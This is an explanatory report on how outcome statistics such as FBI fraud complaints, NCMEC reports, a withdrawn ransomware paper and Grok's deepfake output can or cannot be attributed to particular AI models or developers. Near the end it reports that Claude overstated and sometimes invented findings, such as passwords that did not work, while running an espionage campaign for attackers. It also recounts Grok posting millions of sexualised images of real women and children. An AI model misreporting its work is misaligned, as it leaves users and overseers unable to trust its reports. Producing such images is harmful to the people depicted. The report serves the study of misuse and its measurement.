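# Attributing trends in real-world harm to a specific AI system or developer

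## Outcome statistics and the claims they are meant to test

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are models that people can use for many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists text, images and audio among their outputs, and notes that businesses often adapt them to specialised applications. This breadth extends to harmful uses, since a model that can draft a tenant's letter to a landlord can also draft a letter that impersonates a bank.

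Outcome statistics are population-level counts or rates of a harm, such as fraud losses, cyberattacks, self-harm or biological incidents. Police forces, health agencies and banks were collecting them long before current AI models existed, and they usually do not record which AI model, if any, someone used. Developers and regulators would like to use these statistics to check whether a released model is as safe as its developer argued. This requires attribution, the inference that a particular model or developer caused a stated part of a harm or of a change in its rate.

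### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, arguments that the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an imagined AI system, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes assumptions about who can reach the model, how well its safeguards work and how much more capable it may become before the developer has to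 write a new safety case.

Many of these assumptions concern the world outside the laboratory. A developer that claims "our safeguards keep this model from materially increasing fraud" can test before release how often the model refuses to write a scam. But whether fraud increases also depends on how hard fraudsters try to get round the refusals, what other tools they have, and how many of their targets pay.

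*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might put numbers on a claim of this kind. The hypothetical developer first estimates the risk in a world without the AI assistant, based on how long a novice would need to cause large-scale harm and how long novices are willing to spend. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then measures how much effort it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer uses that measurement to estimate the risk with the safeguarded assistant in use, and subtracts the first estimate from the second. The difference must stay below a threshold set in advance. The claim is therefore a comparison with a world that nobody will observe, and a statistic can confirm or refute it only if it supports the same comparison.

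A safety case can also go out of date. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI work for concentrating on the decision to release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain a safety case until the system goes out of service. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes some way towards that practice. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. They must update the document if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined it. Examples of such grounds include serious incidents involving the model "or a similar model". A rise in a national statistic is not listed, but it could fall under the last example, developments suggesting that the risk assessment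 is materially inaccurate.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers use both lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as fraud losses or deaths. A leading indicator measures something that should predict harm, or the condition of the controls that should prevent it. Sources differ on how to classify near misses. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, counts a near miss as a lagging indicator because a control has already failed. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020), by the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, treats near misses as partly leading because a run of them suggests that something worse is coming.

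Tests of whether AI models can assist fraud are a good example of a leading indicator. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 language models, using scenarios involving romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Graders used criteria developed with law-enforcement experts to assess whether a model produced material that a fraudster could use directly and whether it gathered information better than a basic web search. Such results can show which models would help a fraudster most, but they don't measure victims or losses, so a further argument is needed to connect them to actual fraud.

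Outcome statistics are attractive mainly because they remove the need to infer harm from some other measurement. In *Leading and Lagging Metrics* (2020), Koopman describes lagging metrics as direct measurements of the outcome and insists that anyone relying on leading metrics must argue why they predict it. Fraud losses need no such argument because they are the harm that the safety case was about. The figures also come from agencies with no stake in the model's reputation, and they include victims no tester thought of. International bodies already use such evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on statistics of publicly recorded AI incidents, alongside model evaluations and expert judgement, to assess which risks have turned into actual harm.

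The usual objection to lagging indicators is that they arrive too late. HSE warns chemical plants against relying on failure data, partly because chance often decides whether a failed control leads to a minor event or a catastrophe. It recommends pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one for every important control. For self-driving vehicles, *In use monitoring of AVs*, from the transport consultancy TRL, similarly advises regulators against a single measure based on traffic safety statistics. General-purpose AI adds a further difficulty, because even a timely and accurate count of the harm may provide little information about a particular model.

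*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) reserves the term "safety performance indicator" for a metric that has a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in a safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. National fraud losses on their own do not qualify, because they have no threshold and are not tied to a claim.

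### What a 26% rise would have to survive

Suppose a country's recorded fraud losses were $1,000 million in the year before a developer released a model and $1,260 million in the year after. The developer's safety case claimed that the model would not materially increase fraud, and critics point to the 26% rise. Somebody has to answer five questions before that figure has any bearing on the claim, and each answer can change the figure a good deal.

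1. Was the rise real? Perhaps banks began to report cases that they used to absorb quietly, worth $100 million a year. Counted in the same way, the earlier total would have been $1,100 million and the rise about 15%. A backlog of unprocessed reports would push the correction the other way.
2. Was AI involved? Say that investigators find machine-written messages or cloned voices in cases worth $300 million.
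3. Which model? Of that $300 million, cases worth $90 million lead back to the newly released model. The rest involve other models, or ones that nobody can identify.
4. Compared with what? Had the model never existed, the fraudsters would have switched to a rival model or an old script and taken $60 million of the $90 million anyway. The remaining $30 million is loss that would not have occurred without this model.
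5. Whose share? The same $30 million also depended on another company's voice-cloning tool and on banks that missed warning signs, so someone must decide how much of it to assign to the developer.

On these invented figures, losses were $1,260 million with the model and would have been $1,230 million without it, so the model raised fraud by about 2.4%. The developer's claim is false if "materially" was defined as more than 1%, but true if it was defined as more than 5%. The published 26% rise is the same under either definition. Corrections can also make the estimate larger than the published figure. If new bank checks would otherwise have cut fraud sharply that year, a model could have added more than the whole recorded rise.

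Real investigators rarely have figures like these for even the early questions. On whether a rise is real, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much AI is used, and how often each use causes harm. Databases also typically file AI incidents under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for that delay and uses Google search trends to help separate changes in risk from surges of public attention. On whether AI was involved, Bengio and colleagues find that scams and fraud using AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited, so investigators generally lack figures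 like the $300 million in the example.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Public discussions of AI harm tend to confuse four claims: that AI was present in a harmful incident, that AI caused the harm, that a specific model caused it, and that a specific developer is responsible for part of the trend in such harms. Each claim after the first requires evidence that the previous one does not.

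Presence is the easiest to establish. A fraudster's seized laptop may hold chat logs, or a victim may have kept a recording of a cloned voice. Definitions of an "AI incident" differ over whether presence is enough, so counts based on different definitions are not interchangeable. As *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) records, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that the development or use of an AI system "caused" harm or infringed human rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, requires only that a system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near-harm. The World Internet Conference's definition covers consequences that a system causes "directly or indirectly".

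Causation requires a comparison, and the comparison differs depending on whether the claim is about AI in general or about one model. In the invented country, suppose that fraudsters with no AI at all could still have taken $180 million of the $300 million, using stock templates and human callers. Then:

- effect of AI = actual losses − losses with no AI = 1,260 − 1,140 = $120 million
- effect of this model = actual losses − losses with every other model still available = 1,260 − 1,230 = $30 million

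Removing one model would prevent less harm than removing all AI, partly because other models cause some of the harm and partly because people who lose access to one model turn to another model or method. In a market with several close substitutes, AI could cause a great deal of fraud even though removing any single model would prevent almost none of it. A developer who says its model made little difference and a critic who says AI made a large one can therefore both be right, and both may cite the same statistic.

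Saying that a developer is responsible for part of a trend is a stronger claim still. A trend is a change in a rate, so a model might be proven to have caused several losses without accounting for much of the year's rise. Responsibility also involves a judgement about conduct, such as whether the developer ignored a known way round its safeguards. And if every developer calculated its own effect by estimating what losses would have been without its model, the results need not add up to the $120 million, because some fraud might continue if any one model were unavailable but stop if all of them were. Dividing the total among developers therefore requires a rule that cannot be derived from the statistics.

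### Why cars and medicines are easier

Regulators have long used outcome data to monitor products, which is perhaps why the idea seems natural for AI. With a car or a medicine, however, the record usually names the product. A crash filing identifies the vehicle, and a doctor's report of an adverse reaction names the suspected drug. The analyst therefore knows from the start which product is in question, though not whether it caused the harm, since the patient might have fallen ill without the drug. Mengesha and colleagues list vehicle crash filings and drug-safety registries among the authoritative sources from which an analyst can read an estimate directly, and observe that such sources rarely exist for AI harms.

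Makers and operators of such products also tend to know how much people use them, so they can calculate the rate of incidents. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not refute that claim, but the history of the whole fleet can, because the operator knows both how many incidents occurred and how far the fleet drove.

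A fraud report typically records the sum, the date and how the victim paid. The victim seldom knows whether software wrote the messages, let alone whose software it was. The developer may have a log of the conversation in which somebody drafted them, but nothing in it shows that a stranger later lost money. A recital in the EU code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer hears of the incident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an unsolved problem to link records of where businesses have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows.

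Developers can miss harm in three main ways. The harm can happen off the developer's platform, as when a user copies an innocuous-looking letter from a chat window and mails it to a victim. It can happen through an API customer, a business that sells its own product built on the model and sends the model requests through a programming interface. The developer sees these requests but may never learn who made them. The harm can also involve an open-weight derivative, which is a modified copy of a model whose parameters anyone can download. The copy runs on someone else's computer and sends the developer no record.

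## How harms are counted and labelled as AI-related

Few records of harm show whether anyone used AI, so the "AI-related" counts that agencies publish depend on somebody adding a label. Suppose a woman gets a phone call from a man who sounds exactly like her grandson and says he is in jail and needs bail money. She wires it, then learns that her grandson never called. She may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. If she does complain to the authorities, an official will put her report into a category, and somebody has to decide whether AI played a part. She may not think to mention that the voice could be a clone, or she may mention it when the caller was just a good mimic on a bad line.

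Who labels a harm as AI-related varies by statistic. In the FBI's fraud figures, the victim in effect adds the label. In American reports of child sexual abuse material, the technology company that files the report usually adds it, and in a widely quoted study of ransomware, the researchers did.

### Fraud complaints to the FBI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The report lists 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) as AI-related. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

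An appendix defines a complaint as "AI related" if its information contains a reference to artificial intelligence. Under this loose test, a complaint from a man who lost his savings to a fake company selling an "AI trading bot" would count even if a person typed every message he received. If a woman spent six months writing to a chatbot that she took for a widowed engineer, her complaint would count only if she came to suspect it was a chatbot and said so. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the notes on method mention no forensic check of messages or recordings.

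The count can therefore be wrong in both directions:

AI-labelled complaints = (AI-assisted frauds × share reported to IC3 × share of those complainants who mention AI) + complaints that mention AI although the fraudster used none

Suppose a country has 500,000 AI-assisted frauds a year. If victims report 5% of them and one in five complainants mentions AI, 5,000 of these frauds are recorded as AI-related. If news coverage then leads two in five complainants to suspect AI, the count rises to 10,000 even though the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

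Few fraud victims report it. Keith Anderson's 2021 paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, estimated that 4.8% of victims complained to a Better Business Bureau (a private consumer organisation) or a government body. The estimate is dated, since the latest commission survey it uses is from 2017, well before chatbots and cheap voice cloning. It also counts complaints to many organisations besides the FBI.

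Dividing the $893 million in reported losses by the survey's 4.8% complaint rate gives almost $19 billion a year, which is not a reliable estimate of what AI fraud costs Americans. The survey covered mass-market consumer fraud, where many losses are small, whereas the average AI-labelled investment complaint to the FBI involved about $145,000. People who lose that much are presumably more likely to complain than people who buy a diet pill that doesn't work.

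Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost victims more than $8 billion, and infers from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That could well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade article on the figures, describes the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor only if every labelled complaint really involved AI, which the definition does not require. The true cost is probably higher, given how much fraud goes unreported, but the complaints can't be used to estimate how much higher.

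The share of complaints that mention AI varies by type of crime, which also suggests that the label partly measures what victims notice. About 6% of investment complaints mention AI, compared with 0.4% for phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or payments) and 0.5% for business email compromise (in which fraudsters impersonate a company's executives or suppliers). Yet the FBI gives official-sounding emails as an example of what chat generators do well. Victims can recognise a faked celebrity video once someone points it out, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it. Age may matter too, since 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 mention AI, against 1.6% from people aged 60 and over, though the two groups also suffer different crimes.

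The FBI's table of AI-related complaints by type of crime adds up to 13,496, about 60% of the 22,364 total. The table therefore doesn't show what kind of crime Americans reported in the other roughly 8,900 complaints.

None of these figures shows a trend. According to a note in the FBI's three-year comparison for older victims, IC3 did not capture the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion. The labelled losses could account for about a fifth of that $4.3 billion rise if fraudsters had not used AI at all in 2024, but for none of it if they had used AI as much in 2024 as in 2025.

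The report names no AI model either, and refers to "chat generators" and "voice cloning" in general terms. By contrast, the FBI lists the ten ransomware variants that victims reported most often, including Akira and Medusa, and calculates that they account for 56.8% of reported ransomware incidents. Ransomware gangs generally identify themselves so that victims know whom to pay, whereas a fraudster has no reason to tell a victim which chatbot drafted a letter.

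### Child-abuse reports and Amazon's training data

American technology companies have to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports on to police. NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. If these totals are taken at face value, the problem grew more than 300-fold in two years.

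Companies label their reports to NCMEC as AI-related by ticking a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form. According to the form's technical documentation, the box means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But companies also tick it when a user typed a request for abuse material, when a user tried to upload a known abuse image to an AI tool, or when a developer found such an image in the data it was collecting to train a model. These reports look alike unless the company adds an explanation in a free-text field.

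In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A day later the newspaper issued a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, explaining that the figure also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, 380,000 of which came from Amazon. Meanwhile, a press release about a US Senate bill had cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

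The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's January 2026 investigation, gives Amazon's explanation of the reports it had been sending. Before training its models, Amazon scanned data from outside sources, including the public web, and compared the files with a database of known abuse images, using digital fingerprints called hashes. It deleted any match and reported it automatically. A spokesperson said that none of these reports concerned AI-generated material, and that Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced many false positives.

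In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. Pfefferkorn had interviewed companies and NCMEC staff for a Stanford study of such material. Pfefferkorn criticised Amazon for flooding NCMEC with unusable reports, but held NCMEC responsible for the form, which NCMEC had known for about a year that companies were filling in differently. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system. It added that a better form would not help if companies chose to leave out details, and that Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes.

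The figures changed again three months later, when Amazon (2026) disclosed in an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley that its staff had since reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports from training data as abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. The largest single contribution to the 2025 total was therefore not AI-generated, and almost none of it was abuse material. Pfefferkorn's letter, which still described all of the reports as known abuse material, had overstated how many were.

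What remains without Amazon depends on how strictly one defines an AI-related report.

| What the 2025 figure includes | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Every report with a link to generative AI, including Amazon's | 1.5 million |
| The categories NCMEC lists after setting Amazon's reports aside | about 330,000 |
| People possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material | 182,000 |
| People generating or possessing it, without mere attempts | 7,000 |

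The 182,000 comes from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It matches the sum of three categories on NCMEC's generative AI page: the 7,000 in the last row, 30,000 reports of people who uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to generate material, and 145,000 in which people used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file without including a text prompt. A separate 133,000 reports indicate some link to AI but lack the information to show what it was. They make up about 40% of the total left after excluding Amazon's reports.

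These figures suggest a real and probably substantial increase in addition to the spurious one. Pfefferkorn concluded from the Bloomberg story that reports of AI-generated material were very low in volume, and an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports. But the half-year figures already included 75,000 reports from OpenAI, and 182,000 in a year is not a small number. The size of the real increase is uncertain because the 2024 figure may contain the same kind of error. Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports that year. If all of them carried the AI label, the rest of the industry and the public filed about 36,000, and the 330,000 for 2025 is a ninefold increase. If none did, the increase is fivefold.

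The box on the form greatly inflated the number of AI-related reports, but in the same years companies failed to label most of the AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had marked just over 11,000 that way, less than a tenth as many.

Unlike the FBI's complaints, NCMEC's reports include a company's name, but it is the name of the company that filed the report. Amazon's name appeared on more than a million of them because Amazon had searched its training data with a very loose filter. A reader who mistook the table of reporting companies for a list of companies whose models generated the material would have concluded that Amazon's models were the worst in the industry. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it knows of no instance in which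 its models generated such material. This is Amazon's account of its own products, but the million reports are not evidence against it.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled threat actors". The executive summary simplified this to the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

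The calculation began with criminal groups. The researchers judged that eight of them used AI and then counted every attack those groups had carried out in 2024:

815 (LockBit) + 548 (RansomHub) + 314 (Akira) + 189 (ALPHV) + 155 (BlackBasta) + 93 (Cactus) + 84 (DragonForce) + 74 (Funksec) = 2,272

This step fails because a group's use of AI does not show that AI played a part in each of its attacks. Even if a member of LockBit once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note, the group's other 814 attacks could still have involved no AI. To support the 80% figure, the researchers would have needed evidence from individual attacks, such as AI-written code in the software or AI-generated messages to the victim.

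The evidence about the groups was also weak. For Akira, the paper cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. This is a prediction about 2025, so it is a poor basis for labelling 314 attacks from 2024 as AI-related.

The denominator also has a problem, which the public criticism seems to have missed. A later table in the paper gives yearly attacks for ten groups: the eight above plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. The ten groups' 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811, the supposed total of recorded ransomware events. That total therefore appears to leave out attacks by all other groups, which would make 80.83% only the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten. The table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", which by the paper's own method would have made the share 100%.

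By September, the claim appeared without its remaining qualification. Sivesind (2025) reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence".

Security researchers then took the paper apart. Kevin Beaumont, whose comments appear in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, objected that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without evidence, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitored himself. He also pointed out that one of its supposedly AI-driven examples, Emotet, had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, known for halting the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, complained that "used AI" seemed to mean that a group used AI for anything at all, and that the researchers never explained how they had established even that. Some of the groups in the paper had disbanded before 2023, one of them before the first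 GPT model came out. (The paper also gives WannaCry itself as an example of an AI-powered attack.)

Removing the defunct groups would leave the 80.83% figure unchanged, because the paper uses them only as illustrations and they are not among the eight groups in the sum. They are still a reason to distrust the researchers' judgement about who uses AI. The objection to the definition invalidates the figure, because it applies to every attack in the numerator. Beaumont and Hutchins base their assurances that particular groups did not use AI on their own monitoring, and outsiders can rarely prove that a criminal gang did not do something. But the burden was on the researchers to show that the groups did use AI.

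MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was updating the work in response to recent reviews. Michael Siegel, one of its authors, told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also saw a possible conflict of interest, since two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration.

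At the opposite extreme, only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 (0.4%) mentioned AI, and those 16 recorded no losses. The 0.4% and 80.83% figures cover different years and populations, but most of the gap surely comes from who applied the label. A company whose files have been locked can see the ransom demand but has little idea how the attackers wrote their software. Neither figure is a usable estimate of how often AI contributes to ransomware.

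Labelling each piece of malicious software separately is more informative. Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that, of 405 samples with some connection to AI, only 12 had turned up on computers the security company protects. The rest were overwhelmingly demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, the company's analysts matched the samples' digital fingerprints against records from customers' machines and networks.

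This approach ties the AI label to a particular program and separates malware that exists from malware that reaches a target. It doesn't give the share of all malware that involves AI, because the analysts started from samples with a known connection to AI. If a criminal writes code with a chatbot's help and then tidies it up, the code may show no trace of that help. The 405 samples also relate to AI in different ways, ranging from programs that call on a language model while running to installers that only use the name of a popular AI app.

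### How incident databases are built

Agencies like the FBI collect complaints and then label those involving AI, whereas incident databases specifically collect reports of AI-related harm, mostly from the news. The two most prominent databases are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

Anyone can submit a link to a published account of an incident, typically a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether the incident fits the database's definition. If it does, they open a new entry or add the article to an existing one, so fifty articles about the same crash count as one incident. Each entry also lists the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer and those allegedly harmed, which makes the database more useful for attribution than the FBI's complaints. However, the names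 come from press accounts and may be wrong.

The OECD monitor relies mainly on software, which collects a large number of news articles, uses machine-learning models to pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident, and groups articles about the same event. It also collects hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm but did not, so readers can mistake a combined count for a count of harms. The OECD's definition of an incident is the stricter of the two because it requires that AI caused the harm, not just that it was involved. But the classifier relies on the wording of news articles, and an article written the day after a death seldom establishes the cause. The stricter definition may therefore affect the count less than one would expect.

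Both databases miss harms that never become news. Probably few of the 22,364 people who mentioned AI to the FBI had an article written about them. A teenager blackmailed with a faked nude image has good reason to keep it private. The press usually learns of such cases only when police announce an arrest or a family goes to court, so the date of the story may reflect the timing of the legal case more than that of the harm. The databases also miss coverage in languages that their editors or software do not read.

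Counting incidents also obscures the scale of harm. A voice-cloning ring that robs 3,000 pensioners can count as one incident, and so can a chatbot that insults one customer. If the ring doubles its takings, the number of incidents stays at one. But separate articles about individual victims might become several incidents if neither editors nor software link them.

Errors in the press can also enter the record. Software that scanned the news for AI harms would have found reports of a flood of AI-generated abuse images in July 2025 and of AI-powered ransomware that September. The corrections appeared months later as separate stories, and a database has to link them to the earlier reports to correct its count. Editors are better able to do this than an automatic system, provided they see the correction.

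A tally by developer is probably also biased towards companies with famous products, even if their models are no more dangerous than anyone else's. Journalists can write "ChatGPT" and expect readers to know what it is, and some people use the name for any chatbot. If a fraudster ran a modified copy of a downloadable model on a home computer, the article is likely to mention only "AI", and the entry will have no developer to list.

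## Tracing a harm back to a particular model

In January 2026, people were publicly using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and this harm was unusually easy to attribute to a model. Grok has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. A user could ask it to put a stranger in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered photo on X. Each post therefore showed which product had made the image and when it appeared.

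In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used an analytics company's data to count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify pictures as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

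The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Its table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) as sexualised. Of these, 101 probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338 across all the images. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, before allowing for mistakes about people's ages.

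The 41% and 65% figures probably differ mostly because the campaign group also included men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analyzed over 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these shares gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's figure.

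The 1.8 million is therefore the best-supported estimate of the sexualised images of women that Grok posted on X. It counts images rather than victims, and a classifier can't determine whether the person in a picture had agreed to it. The estimate also leaves out images people made in private, which outsiders have no comparable way to count. Conger and colleagues noted that X's new restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

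### Where the identifiers get lost

Most victims of harm involving an AI model don't see which model was used. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write an email that appears to come from a supplier and asks a small firm's accountant to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The firm loses $40,000. It has the email, and its bank has a record of the payment, but whether anyone can connect these to a model depends on how the fraudster accessed the model.

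If the fraudster used the developer's own app, the developer may have an account name, payment details, an IP address, the model version and the whole conversation. When the fraudster pastes the text into an email, only the wording goes with it. A developer that obtains the email can search its logs for that wording, if it has kept them. OpenAI matched comments from one ChatGPT account to posts by six accounts on X, in a case described in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) similarly shows a photo of a data centre next to the AI-edited version that a probably fake account posted on X. Those posts were public, but the accountant's email is in a private inbox, and the developer will see it only if somebody sends it in.

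When a business runs its product on a developer's model through an API, there are two sets of logs. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. In an arrangement like this, OpenAI's records link a request to the insurer's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying business, but may not show which user typed it. The insurer has that information. An investigator would need both companies' logs and a way to match them, such as a request number or an exact time. Hoffmann observes that outsiders generally can't tell which model a harmful system runs on, so the investigator may not know which developer to ask.

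An API key can also identify the wrong party. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes Claude, describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media organisations. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Anthropic points out that using stolen keys helps hide the attacker, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

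Even the model's name can be unreliable when people buy access through a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller that sold cheap access to Claude but silently sent its customers' requests to a different model. If the fraudster had been one of those customers, they could have sincerely but wrongly named Claude in a confession. In the opposite case, according to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders don't have the logs to check Anthropic's account.

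If the model is an open-weight derivative, the evidence is on the computer that ran it. That evidence may include saved prompts and a model file that an examiner can compare with published versions. Police can examine the computer if they seize it. If the fraudster rented it, the hosting company knows who paid but probably not what they ran.

Some systems combine hosted and local models. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models on the agency's premises. Anthropic could document how the consultant built it and ban the account, but the ban had no effect on the platform, and the agency holds any records of how the platform affects the people it monitors.

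Fraudsters and hackers also use several models in turn. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI could see that planning, but any log of the resulting emails would be wherever the DeepSeek model ran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

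Developers sometimes share what they find about misuse that involves several companies' models. When Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that also used other labs' models for tasks other than conversation, it shared its findings with those labs. Sharing findings also prevents double counting. OpenAI confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was the one described in an Anthropic threat report. Without that confirmation, anyone adding up the two companies' published cases would have counted the actor twice. Such exchanges are largely voluntary, and Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 few jurisdictions required anyone to report AI incidents even to a regulator.

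### Requests without victims

A user has to tell the model what to do, so a developer can often see the intent in its logs, but seldom the victim or the loss. It can see more when the model carries out the attack itself. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including running operations against the targets' systems. Anthropic could therefore use its records to connect the model to particular organisations, which might not have been possible with records of a general conversation about hacking.

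Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A log entry of a successful theft is therefore weak evidence that one took place, and the developer needs confirmation from the target. The attackers also appear to have handed their access to other teams. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what happens in Claude, so it would not know what those teams took unless they used Claude too. The case is strong evidence that attackers used this model against these organisations, but it gives no estimate of the damage.

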